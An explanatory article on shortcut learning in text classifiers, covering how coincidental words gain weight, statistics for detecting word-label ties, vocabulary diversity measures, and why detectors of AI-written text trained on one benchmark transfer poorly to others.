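# Shortcut learning from coincidental words in text classifiers trained on narrow data

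## How text classifiers learn from words that coincide with a label

A text classifier is a program that gives each text one label from a fixed set, such as positive or negative. Developers collect texts that already carry labels, and a training algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels on most of those texts. The algorithm works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has no access to the concept behind the label. If hotel guests who liked their stay happen to mention the swimming pool, and guests who disliked their stay happen not to, "pool" predicts a positive label as well as "lovely" does, and the data provide no basis for favouring one word over the other.

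"Pool" is then a token coincidence, meaning a token that occurs mostly with one label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the concept. Most papers use the terms lexical shortcut, spurious correlation or annotation artefact. The problem tends to be worst with narrow data, that is, training texts that share much of their wording because they come from few topics, authors, templates or text generators. A classifier trained on narrow data can do very well on new texts of the same kind but badly on others.

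### Two kinds of test

Developers usually split their labelled texts at random, train on the larger part and test on the rest. Because the split is random, the test texts resemble the training texts, including in any coincidental links between words and labels. Performance on these test texts is the in-distribution score. The out-of-distribution score is performance on texts from another source, topic or period, labelled for the same concept. Either score can be measured as accuracy, F1 or AUROC. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are positive) and recall (the share of positive texts that are flagged), and macro F1 averages it over the classes. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, with 0.5 being chance level.

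In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) defined a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes. At least three rules fit the training pictures (shape, number of white pixels and location), and no test on pictures with the original layout can distinguish between them. Shortcuts are therefore harder to notice than ordinary overfitting. An overfitted text classifier fails on held-out texts from the same source as its training data, whereas one that has learned a shortcut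 passes that test and fails only when the source changes.

### How a token gains weight

The simplest text classifier treats a text as a bag of words. It ignores word order, gives each word a weight, and adds up the weights of the words present. A total above zero means a positive label. Six invented hotel reviews are enough to train one:

| Text | Label |
| --- | --- |
| the pool was lovely | positive |
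| lovely staff and a pool | positive |
| we enjoyed the pool | positive |
| the room was dirty | negative |
| dirty sheets and a draught | negative |
| we disliked the room | negative |

A simple classifier can give each word a weight of ln((a + 1)/(b + 1)), where a is the number of positive texts that contain the word and b is the number of negative texts that do. This is a simplified form of naive Bayes, and adding one to each count keeps the weight finite. "The" occurs in two positive and two negative texts, so its weight is zero. "Lovely" occurs in two positive texts and no negative ones, so its weight is ln 3, or 1.10. "Dirty" occurs in two negative texts and no positive ones, so its weight is −1.10. "Pool" occurs in all three positive texts and no negative ones, so its weight is ln 4, or 1.39, the largest in the vocabulary.

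The classifier labels all six training texts correctly, and it will do well on further reviews from guests who mention the pool only when they are happy. But it labels "the pool was dirty" positive, because the weight of "pool" (1.39) outweighs that of "dirty" (−1.10). It also labels "We disliked the pool" positive, with a score of 0.69, because "disliked" occurred only once in training and has a weight of only −0.69.

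A classifier that learns by gradual correction starts out the same way. Logistic regression with all weights at zero gives every text a 50% chance of being positive. To make the first correction, it subtracts 0.5 from the label (1 or 0) of each text containing a given word, adds up the results, and changes the word's weight in proportion to that sum. The sum is 1.5 for "pool", 1.0 for "lovely" and 0 for "the". Modern neural networks take word order into account, but their starting point is similar. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues note in *Competency Problems* (2021) that the first layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, closely resembles a bag of words with positions attached.

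Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) showed the same effect in a real network in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*. They deleted the word "honestly" from a set of Yelp reviews with ratings from one to five stars, then put it back at controlled rates: in no one-star reviews, a quarter of two-star reviews, and so on up to every five-star review. They then fine-tuned BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that researchers often turn into classifiers, on these reviews. It reached 63.4% accuracy on test reviews with the same pattern and 36.4% on test reviews with the pattern reversed. On short texts labelled with one of four emotions, accuracy fell from 91.4% to 20.3%. A classifier that ignored "honestly" would have scored about the same with either pattern. The planted link between word and label was stronger than most natural ones, so these drops are closer to a worst case than to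 a typical one.

The reviews also contained plenty of genuine evidence, and the network could in principle have used only that. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) collects several reasons why networks often rely on shortcuts instead. A label gives the right answer without the reason for it, so the training objective does not penalise a shortcut. Training also tends to favour whatever is easiest to learn, and a single word is easier to learn than the tone of a paragraph. Where the genuine evidence is noisier than the coincidental word, the word predicts the training labels better.

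### Measuring the tie between a word and a label

Researchers who look for such words in a dataset have often ranked them by pointwise mutual information (PMI). For a word x and a label y,

PMI = log( p̂(y | x) / p̂(y) ),

where p̂(y | x) is the label's share among occurrences of the word and p̂(y) its share overall. In the hotel corpus the PMI of "pool" with the positive label is ln(1/0.5), or 0.69. That of "enjoyed" is also 0.69, though it occurred only once. A strict PMI ranking therefore puts one-off words at the top, and people who use it have to add a cut-off for rare words, which is arbitrary.

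Gardner and colleagues proposed a statistic that takes the count into account:

z = (p̂ − p0) / √( p0(1 − p0)/n ).

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that carry the label, and p0 is the share expected if the word and label were unrelated (1/2 for two balanced classes, 1/3 for three). The denominator is the standard error of p̂, so z is the number of standard errors between the observed share and the expected one. If a word occurs 100 times, 75 of them in one of two balanced classes, then z = 0.25/√(0.25/100) = 0.25/0.05 = 5. A word that occurs four times, three of them in one class, has the same PMI but a z of only 1.

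They applied this test to SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labelled entailment, contradiction or neutral, depending on whether the second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. Because they tested 28,000 words at once, they used a strict threshold, equivalent to a z of about 4.96. With two balanced classes, a word seen 100 times would have to appear with one label roughly 75% of the time to pass, while a word seen 10,000 times would need only 52.5%. The test therefore detects weak associations in common words as well as strong ones. "Nobody" has a very strong association with contradiction in SNLI. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) counts 2,368 training pairs with that word labelled contradiction and 13 with another label, which gives a z of about 68. But the two words with the highest z for neutral are "for"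 and "to", and the word with the highest z for entailment is "there".

Even slight associations between a word and a label can affect the trained model. Gardner and colleagues took the 50 words with the highest z for each label and the 50 with the lowest, and fed each word alone to a classifier trained on SNLI. Compared with the low-z words, the high-z words raised the predicted probability of their label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, a similar dataset about a hundredth of the size, the gap was 2.2 points. The researchers admit that one-word inputs are very unnatural. A model may treat the same word differently inside a sentence.

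A model can also ignore a pattern that is strongly tied to a label in the data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested this by editing texts to remove a suspicious pattern while keeping the correct label the same, then checking whether the prediction changed. Of ten patterns with a solid statistical tie to a label in MNLI, another sentence-pair dataset, BERT used nine and the related model RoBERTa used six. The one that neither used (a premise with "always" or "every" and a hypothesis with "never" or "no") raised the odds of its label about tenfold. Editing is an imprecise test, since removing a pattern always changes something else too. Still, the difference between the two models shows that z describes a dataset, and that a separate experiment is needed to find out how a classifier uses it.

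### Why narrow data ties common words to labels

Some ties are accidents of sampling and others have a cause. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) illustrates the second kind with the tides, which correlate with how bright the night is because both depend on the moon. For text, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, distinguish three routes by which a word can become tied to a label:

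- The label can produce the word. "Nobody" in SNLI is an example: crowd workers wrote the hypotheses to order, and a quick way to contradict a sentence is to negate it.
- A third factor can influence both word and label, as the moon does with tide and brightness.
- The collection process can keep texts in which word and label agree and lose the others.

The third route would explain a pattern reported in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024), which flags a dozen datasets where keywords alone predict the label suspiciously well. In one set of tweets, nearly every tweet that mentions a politician is labeled "false", and only those about Trump have more varied labels. This would happen if the collectors had taken their political tweets mainly from lists of refuted claims.

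Collecting more data in the same biased way does not remove the bias. Gardner and colleagues modelled a biased collector who draws texts from a balanced pool and, whenever a certain word appears with the negative label, discards the text with probability r. Among the remaining texts with that word, the positive share is 1/(2 − r). With r = 2/3, that share is 75% however many texts the collector gathers, while the z-statistic for the word's association with the label keeps rising.

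Narrow data can make a word coincide with a label even when the collector is unbiased. The formula for z is correct only if the n occurrences are independent, and texts from the same author, topic or template are not. In a hypothetical example, a word occurs in 100 texts, 25 from each of four sources, and one coin toss per source decides the label of all its texts. The probability that all 100 texts share a label is 2 × (1/2)^4 = 12.5%. For 100 independently labeled texts, it would be 2 × (1/2)^100, or about 1.6 × 10^−30.

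A less extreme outcome can also mislead. Half the time, the four sources split three to one, which gives the 75 to 25 division of the worked case above and a z of 5 for the more frequent label. If the unanimous outcome is included, coin tosses alone produce a z of 5 or more in 62.5% of cases. The 100 texts provide only four independent observations of how the word and the label go together. With n = 4 in the formula, a share of 75% gives a z of 1.

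This is also why the coincidences turn up among frequent words. In varied data, the more often an unrelated word occurs, the closer its share under each label comes to one half. In narrow data, the same vocabulary recurs across texts, so a word can occur hundreds of times but come from only four sources, and its share need not approach one half. If 200 common words each came from their own set of four such sources, we would expect about 25 to match a label perfectly by chance. Training also favors frequent words over rare ones, because a weight on a frequent word improves the fit on many texts at once. That weight also improves the fit on held-out texts from the same sources.

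Real sources rarely carry only one label, so the effect is milder in practice than in the illustration. The closest published argument, also from Gardner and colleagues, concerns the people who write or label the texts. Each person has habits that tie certain words to certain labels. If those habits are unrelated, their effects average out as more people contribute, but adding annotators doesn't remove habits that everyone shares or picks up from the instructions.

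### Predicting labels from stop words

If common words pick up labels this easily, a classifier should be able to learn something from stop words alone, such as "and", "of" and "the". Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*. They deleted everything except the stop words from each text, shuffled them, and trained BERT on the result. They used six two-class datasets: film reviews from IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), tweets sorted into positive and negative emotions, Yelp reviews, and BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage. They also built a simpler classifier that only compares how often each stop word occurs in the two classes. All datasets were balanced, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

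| Dataset | BERT, full text (%) | BERT, shuffled stop words (%) | Stop-word frequencies only (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDb | 94.2 | 68.7 | 64.3 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 85.2 | 60.5 | 60.4 |
| Twitter emotions | 98.4 | 57.8 | 58.2 |
| SST | 92.4 | 60.3 | 62.4 |
| Yelp | 97.6 | 77.3 | 70.4 |
| BoolQ | 66.9 | 63.1 | 57.5 |

Every figure is above chance. BoolQ is the most problematic case, because a classifier can achieve over three quarters of the full-text classifier's margin over guessing from shuffled stop words alone.

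The evidence is more mixed on whether classifiers that see the full text rely on stop words. Liusie and colleagues trained two networks with the same architecture on complete IMDb reviews, one starting from BERT's pre-trained weights and the other from random weights. Given only the shuffled stop words from IMDb reviews, the pre-trained network scored 57.7% and the randomly initialized one 60.0%, so both had learned some of the link between stop words and labels. On full tweets, they scored 71.2% and 59.1%. The randomly initialized network's predictions on tweets followed the stop-word patterns of IMDb reviews, although the tweets' true labels did not. The pre-trained network showed this effect only mildly. Pre-training on a wide range of text seems to reduce reliance on this coincidence without eliminating it.

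The researchers hold that shuffled stop words should have no causal relationship with the label, but their list, from the software library NLTK, includes "no" and "not". A reviewer who often writes "not" may well be complaining. Some of the accuracy in the table could therefore come from words that carry a little real evidence about the label, though how much depends on what one counts as real evidence.

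### Which words may a classifier use?

Gardner and colleagues take the strictest position. They argue that in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Their example is "amazing", which is associated with positive film reviews. A competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone, because it can be negated or sarcastic. On this view, a fair dataset is one in which every word is equally common under every label.

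*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses the example "the pizza was amazing". Suppose both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive reviews. Some reviewers may dislike pizza, but hardly any would use "amazing" as an insult. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

He made this precise with a small grammar that generates sentences about pizza and sushi. A parameter α sets how strongly food and sentiment are correlated. At α = 0.5, three quarters of the pizza sentences are positive, even though the grammar is built so that swapping the food never changes the sentiment. So a word can be informative without having any effect on the label. A word can also affect the label without being informative. If exactly half of the sentences contain a negation, whatever their sentiment, then neither "delicious"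 nor "isn't" predicts the label by itself, yet changing either one flips it. For all the words to be uninformative, α has to be zero and negation has to occur exactly half the time. Natural text will almost never meet those conditions, and a longer grammar adds more. He concludes that counts cannot identify the harmful correlations, and that somebody has to supply knowledge about the task.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, express the same distinction as two quantities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the word with another that fits the context would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that inserting the word into a text with a different label would change that text's label to the one in question. "Titanic" in a film review scores about zero on both. "Not" scores high on necessity and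 low on sufficiency because the label often depends on it, but only in combination with other words.

Cues that are irrelevant to the label behave differently in training from cues that are part of the evidence for it. Researchers compared an irrelevant cue, a "!!" added to the end of a sentence, with one that is part of the evidence, the overlap in wording between premise and hypothesis. For each cue, they balanced the labels, trained on one group of texts (such as those with "!!" or those with high overlap) and tested on the other group. Performance carried over to the other group for the punctuation but varied widely for the overlap. Erasing the punctuation cue from the network's internal representation did little damage, while erasing the overlap cue did a lot.

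Even the strict position does not remove all shortcuts. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives a training set of four texts: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word occurs once with each label, so every z is zero. A classifier can still memorise the four pairs, and it will then get "not very good" wrong because it has learned that "very good" is positive. One could go on to balance pairs, then triples, but once every combination is balanced, the data contain nothing left to learn. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) points out that the z test considers only one feature at a time, and instead trains logistic regression on single words and word pairs together to see whether they predict a benchmark's answers.

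Part of this disagreement is about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that exploiting "amazing" is useful for sorting film reviews accurately, but they object to calling the result language understanding. For someone who wants a classifier to keep working on texts from a new source, Eisenstein's distinction is more useful, because "amazing" will probably still be praise there and "pizza" may not be. A high z is then a reason to examine a word, but deciding whether the classifier should rely on it requires knowledge of the task or a test on another source. Such tests can be hard to interpret, because a low out-of-distribution score can come from unfamiliar material as well as from a shortcut. Joshi and colleagues evaluated the same RoBERTa model on two sets of pairs with high word overlap where the hypothesis does not follow from the premise. It scored 93.6% on one and 56.2% on the other,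 which also contained sentence constructions that were rare in training.

### Measures of vocabulary diversity

Texts in a narrow dataset share much of their wording, so one possible measure of narrowness is vocabulary diversity, the number of different tokens a body of text uses relative to its length. It can be computed in several ways.

The oldest measure is the type-token ratio (TTR), the number of distinct tokens divided by the total number of tokens. The hotel corpus has 14 distinct words among 26, so its TTR is 0.54. Appending a second copy of the corpus halves the TTR to 0.27, because the total doubles and no new word appears. The ratio also falls as ordinary prose gets longer, because common words keep coming back. Heaps' law, an empirical regularity, describes how fast it falls. The number of distinct tokens in a text of n tokens is roughly V(n) = K·n^β, where K and β are constants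 for the kind of text and β is below 1. With K = 40 and β = 0.5, a text of 10,000 tokens has 4,000 distinct ones and a TTR of 0.40, while a text of a million tokens of the same kind has 40,000 and a TTR of 0.04. Comparing the TTRs of two datasets of different sizes is therefore close to meaningless, and it is safer to compare their fitted K and β.

A simpler fix is to compute the type-token ratio on segments of fixed length and average the results. The moving-average version slides a window along the text. Both methods remove most of the effect of text length, but a short window can't detect the repetition of a phrase that appears once in each of thousands of documents.

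The compression ratio measures how much wording is repeated across a set of texts. It is the size of the joined texts divided by their size after compression with a program such as gzip. Repetition compresses well, so a high ratio means low diversity. Some descriptions invert the fraction, so figures are comparable only if they use the same direction. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) found that this ratio agrees well with most slower measures of repeated wording. It also warns that length distorts nearly all of these scores, so any report of them should state the length.

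*Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues, 2026) reports a compression ratio of 2.75 for OASST2, a collection of instructions that volunteers wrote for chatbots, and 118.20 for RT-1, a set of commands to a kitchen robot. RT-1's ratio is so high because its 3.7 million commands contain only 577 different ones, built from 49 different words.

We can compute these numbers quickly before any training. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses the TTR as one of 24 features to predict how well a language model will score after fine-tuning. But a token coincidence is a relation between words and labels, and none of these measures takes the labels into account. If we swap "pool" and "room" in the first and fourth hotel reviews, so that they read "the room was lovely" and "the pool was dirty", the corpus still has 14 distinct words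 among 26 and a TTR of 0.54. However, the weight of "pool" falls from 1.39 to 0.41, and the classifier now labels "we disliked the pool" correctly.

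## Detectors of AI-written text that score well only on their own benchmark

A detector of AI-written text is a classifier with two labels, human and AI. Universities use them to look for cheating, so a wrong label can lead to a false accusation. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained the same four kinds of detector on each of two benchmarks and tested every detector on both.

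The benchmarks come from two competitions in 2025. PAN CLEF has 23,707 training texts, made up of essays, news and fiction. Many of its human texts are novels from Project Gutenberg or were written by people trying to disguise their style. COLING has 610,767 English training texts, including peer reviews, student essays, scientific papers and news. Its AI texts come from a wider range of language models than PAN CLEF's.

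The researchers turned each text into 38 numbers, such as its word count, number of paragraphs, type-token ratio (TTR) and share of pronouns, and trained the detectors on the 30 most useful for each benchmark instead of on the words themselves. A shortcut in these detectors is therefore a coincidence between the label and some habit of style or formatting, rather than a particular word, but it causes the same trouble when the source of the texts changes. Of the four classifiers, logistic regression and a support vector machine (SVM) add up weighted features, while random forest and XGBoost combine many decision trees.

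| Classifier | F1, trained and tested on PAN CLEF | F1, trained on PAN CLEF, tested on COLING | F1, trained and tested on COLING | F1, trained on COLING, tested on PAN CLEF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVM | 97.34 | 76.59 | 76.79 | 78.05 |
| XGBoost | 96.94 | 67.23 | 78.53 | 78.56 |
| Random forest | 95.82 | 74.86 | 80.25 | 79.95 |
| Logistic regression | 95.48 | 76.53 | 75.50 | 82.84 |

XGBoost trained on PAN CLEF lost almost 30 points when tested on COLING. The detectors trained on COLING lost almost nothing when tested on PAN CLEF, and logistic regression gained seven points.

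### Is COLING more diverse, or is PAN CLEF easier?

Pudasaini and colleagues suggest two explanations, and think both may be true. COLING may be more diverse, so that detectors trained on it learn cues that hold more widely. It may also be the harder benchmark, which would explain why scores drop when detectors trained elsewhere are tested on COLING, but not when detectors trained on COLING are tested elsewhere.

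They did not measure the diversity of either dataset as a whole. They do report the average type-token ratio (TTR) of single texts, which is slightly higher in COLING (0.63 for human texts and 0.61 for AI texts, against 0.56 and 0.59 in the other dataset). But COLING texts are less than half as long, and shorter texts have higher TTRs. An average over single texts also misses wording that recurs from one text to another. COLING clearly covers more genres and generators, but its training set is also 26 times larger, so comparing the two datasets can't separate the effect of variety from that of size.

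Most of the detectors' F1 scores on the benchmark they weren't trained on are close to or below what a detector would get by answering "AI" every time. If a share p of the test texts is AI-written, such a detector has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). That is 78.4 for the PAN CLEF test set, where p is 64.4%, and 77.1 for a sample of 10,000 COLING test texts, where p is 62.8%. Three of the four detectors trained on COLING score within two points of 78.4 on PAN CLEF, and all four trained on PAN CLEF score below 77.1 on COLING. Two of the detectors trained on COLING score below 77.1 even on COLING.

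A detector with a lower F1 than labelling every text as AI would give may still be useful, because F1 penalises over-flagging only lightly when most of the texts are AI-written. The researchers give full counts for one detector, the random forest trained on COLING, which was the best of the four on that benchmark. It found 6,141 of the 6,280 AI texts in the sample, but it also labelled 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts (74%) as AI. These counts give an F1 of about 81, but a macro F1, the competition's official measure, of only about 60.

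The COLING detectors' scores started low and had little room to fall, so their steadiness is weak evidence of robustness. Comparing detectors on the same test set is more informative. On COLING, the SVM and logistic regression trained on PAN CLEF do about as well as those trained on COLING. On PAN CLEF, the detectors trained on COLING score 13 to 19 points below those trained on PAN CLEF. By this comparison, the COLING detectors are the ones that transfer badly, although even detectors trained on COLING score low there, which leaves less room for a gap to appear.

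PAN CLEF seems to be the easier benchmark for a detector trained on it. Its human texts contain 14.1 grammatical errors on average and its AI texts 6.4, while the COLING averages are 5.3 and 4.5. Sentence length also varies much more in human texts than in AI texts in PAN CLEF, but only a little more in COLING. However, the detectors trained on COLING benefited little from the large differences in PAN CLEF, so an easy test set doesn't explain their results very well either.

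Results on a third dataset, Ghostbuster, are mixed. Averaging the outputs of the four classifiers from each benchmark gave an F1 of 94.6 for PAN CLEF and 87.1 for COLING. With only the best single detector from each, COLING did better, with 78.6 against 64.0. Both of those scores are below the 80 that a detector would get by labelling every text AI, since two thirds of the Ghostbuster texts are AI-written. Another test used texts from three language models released after both benchmarks. The PAN CLEF detector missed 23% of the texts from GPT-5.2 but under 1% of those from Gemini 3 Pro, while the COLING detector missed 3% and 18%. That test contained no human texts, so a detector that labels most texts AI has an advantage.

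### What the detectors relied on

Pudasaini and colleagues used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. On COLING, the most important features were the number of paragraphs and how well the text compresses. The human texts that the random forest classified correctly had a median of 17 paragraphs, while the human texts it mistook for AI and the AI texts it classified correctly both had a median of one. Line breaks depend partly on how somebody collected and stored a text, so a person whose essay arrives as a single block risks being falsely accused of using AI.

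On PAN CLEF the most important feature was part-of-speech diversity, the entropy of a text's mix of nouns, verbs and so on. Its average is about 2.2 in PAN CLEF and 12.0 in COLING. The COLING figure is odd, because entropy over around 50 word classes can't exceed log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits. Either it is a misprint or the researchers computed the feature differently for the two datasets. If they computed it differently, part of the drop in the detector's score from PAN CLEF to COLING would be due to measurement error rather than a shortcut.

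I.e., the headline comparison is shakier than it looks.

 The general finding doesn't depend on it, however, because better-controlled studies have found similar drops.

### Better-controlled comparisons

Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, paired every human text with AI texts of similar length on the same topic. They used seven language models and six styles of prompt, and removed giveaways such as bullet points and "Certainly!". They trained each detector on one combination of model, prompt and source, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Detectors were nearly perfect on the kind of text they were trained on, but the accuracy of those trained on scientific abstracts fell to as low as 57% on news articles, even though the same language model had written the AI texts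 in both.

They then checked whether 80 linguistic features, such as verb tense and pronoun use, could account for the losses. Many features correlated with accuracy when the language model changed, but none did when the source changed, once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. So no single stylistic feature on the list explained what the detectors had learned from the abstracts.

A detector's score can collapse even when the topic stays the same. Doughman, Afzal and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limitations of Detecting Machine-Generated Text*, trained a RoBERTa detector on scientific abstracts, where it reached a macro F1 of 0.99. On abstracts from another collection, some of them by a different language model, it scored 0.33. With balanced classes, a detector that gives every text the same answer gets that score. A SHAP analysis ranked punctuation marks and whitespace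 among the detector's most important inputs, and these tokens vary with how a collection was prepared.

The kind of change that lowers a detector's performance most varies between studies. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a RoBERTa detector trained on ChatGPT's answers to one set of questions had an AUROC of at least 0.976 on five other language models' answers to similar questions. A different detector with the same training data scored between 0.499 and 0.607 on a second set of questions, whichever model had written the answers. But a new generator can also lower performance sharply. Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Generator Barrier*, trained BERT on text from six families of language models and tested it on text from a seventh. Accuracy was 96.7% when the seventh family was EleutherAI's and 60.9% when it was FLAN-T5. The wording of the prompt seems to matter less than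 the choice of generator, which had the larger effect in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026).

Pu and colleagues also provide some evidence that diverse training data helps, which the COLING comparison lacks. They kept the training set at 12,000 texts and raised the number of generator families from two to five. BERT's accuracy on the unseen FLAN-T5 family rose from 51.2% to 58.1%, though accuracy barely changed for one of the five methods they tried. The experiment with an artificial vocabulary, described later, tests vocabulary diversity under controlled conditions.

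### Why the best validation score can pick the shortcut

A simple calculation shows how a detector can improve on its own benchmark while getting worse elsewhere. Suppose that the two classes are equally common and that each text contains two cues. One cue reflects the concept the detector is meant to learn and points to the correct label 80% of the time in every source. The other is a token that points to the correct label 95% of the time in the training source and 50% of the time elsewhere. Given the correct label, the two cues err independently.

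The most accurate way to combine independent cues is to add their log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The log-odds are ln(0.80/0.20), or 1.39, for the concept cue and ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, for the token. Because the token's log-odds are larger, the combined prediction follows the token whenever the two cues conflict. The best rule for the training source therefore gives the same answers as the token alone.

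Now consider rules that follow the token in only some of the conflicts:

| Share of conflicts in which the rule follows the token | Accuracy on the training source | Accuracy elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% (concept cue only) | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 65% |
| 100% (token only) | 95% | 50% |

For every point a detector gains on its training source, it loses two points on other sources. Developers usually train several candidates and keep the one that scores highest on validation texts set aside from the same source. Here that procedure selects the rule that does no better than chance on new sources, and adding validation texts makes it select that rule more reliably.

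Real texts usually contain more than one concept cue. Two independent cues of the same strength add up to 2.77, slightly less than the token, but three add up to 4.16 and can outweigh it if they all point to the same class. A detector that has learned a strong shortcut may therefore still classify the clearest cases correctly, and its accuracy on a new source may stay above chance.

### Simplicity bias

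In this example, the classifier relies on the token because it is the better predictor on the training source. Training may favour a simple cue even when it is the worse predictor. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using artificial data in which they could measure each feature's simplicity exactly. They counted the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. A feature that is high for one class and low for the other needs one piece. If the classes alternate in five bands along the feature's range, it needs four.

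When a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly, the trained networks used only the simple one. The researchers tested this by shuffling feature values across the test examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones changed nothing. They then added noise to the simple feature so that it could be right at most 95% of the time, and left the complex features perfectly predictive. The networks still relied on the simple feature, which lowered their accuracy even on in-distribution data.

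They found the same preference in pictures that showed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or a truck. Either the digit or the vehicle was enough to identify the label, but the networks ignored the vehicle. Combining several networks did not help, because they all had the same preference. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later rigorously defined this bias and established it for networks with a single hidden layer.

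None of the experiments by Shah and colleagues used text. Their results could plausibly extend to it, since a single token is a very simple feature. But a pre-trained language model already has features that summarise many words, so what counts as simple may be different for it than for a network trained from random weights.

### Do the two scores usually rise together?

Large comparisons have mostly found that models with higher in-distribution scores also have higher out-of-distribution scores. If shortcuts usually worked as in the 95/80 example, models with higher in-distribution scores would tend to have lower out-of-distribution scores. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reported a strong positive correlation across many architectures, training set sizes and training durations. All the tasks it lists involve images, such as identifying wild animals or classifying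 satellite photographs, but an earlier study of question-answering models found a positive correlation for text as well.

In the example, the two scores can also rise together. If the token were right 85% of the time on the new source instead of 50%, following it would raise accuracy from 80% to 85% there and from 80% to 95% on the training source. The scores would also rise together if the models differed mainly in how well they detect the concept cue. For one score to fall as the other rises, the token must become less reliable than the concept cue on the new source, and the models must differ in how much they rely on the token.

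Teney, Lin and colleagues, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023), argue that the choice of models in earlier studies hid cases where out-of-distribution accuracy falls as in-distribution accuracy rises. Their main example is Camelyon17, a set of tissue images whose training and test images come from different hospitals. They retrained the last layer of ten networks many times, recorded accuracy after each pass through the data, and added a method that pushes models to use different features. In most of the networks, once in-distribution accuracy passed a certain point, further gains went with lower out-of-distribution accuracy. The pattern disappeared when they kept only the fully trained models and plotted all ten networks together. Studies that select models by validation score discard the models that would reveal a trade-off.

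They found inverse patterns in four of five further datasets. In the one text dataset, a small BERT model sorted abstracts of scientific papers into 172 subject categories, with training and test papers from different periods. The passes with the best in-distribution accuracy were not the most accurate on papers from the other period. They also point to published results on three benchmarks of the sentence-pair task from the previous section, where methods that improved one score tended to lower the other. They don't claim to know how common such cases are, but expect them mainly where the new source differs a lot from the old one.

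A positive correlation between benchmark scores and scores on new texts can also hide an inverse one in some of those texts. In the 95/80 example, suppose the token remains 95% reliable in four fifths of the new texts and drops to 50% in the rest. A model that switches from the concept cue to the token improves from 80% to 86% on the new texts overall, so its benchmark score and its score on new texts appear to rise together. In the remaining fifth, however, its accuracy falls from 80% to 50%.

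Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched real benchmarks for groups of test examples on which models with better in-distribution scores did worse. They trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset. In a set of chest X-rays, the correlation between in-distribution scores and scores on the test examples was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, over three quarters of the total. Their one text dataset, CivilComments, consists of online comments labelled toxic or not toxic. The correlation was about −0.3 on 25,000 of its 52,823 comments.

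A search for negative correlations will tend to find some, so the controls are important. The researchers chose the examples with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the examples that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, so the selected subsets are not just collections of hard cases. For the comments, though, the correlation of −0.3 is weak, and it is unclear what the selected comments have in common, so the evidence for inverse relations is considerably stronger for images than for text. Still, the relation can be positive or negative, and someone choosing a detector needs labelled texts from another source to find out which.

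### Word overlap as a predictor of scores

Labelled texts from a new source are expensive, so it would be useful to predict a score from the wording alone. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, tested a measure of this kind on language models, though not on classifiers. Their unigram cross-entropy is

UCE = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w),

where Q(w) is the share of word w in the benchmark, P(w) its share in the training text, and the sum runs over the benchmark's vocabulary. If a benchmark used only two words, equally often, and each made up a quarter of the training text, the UCE would be 2 bits. If each made up only an eighth, it would be 3 bits. Lower values mean that the training text spends more of its length on the benchmark's words.

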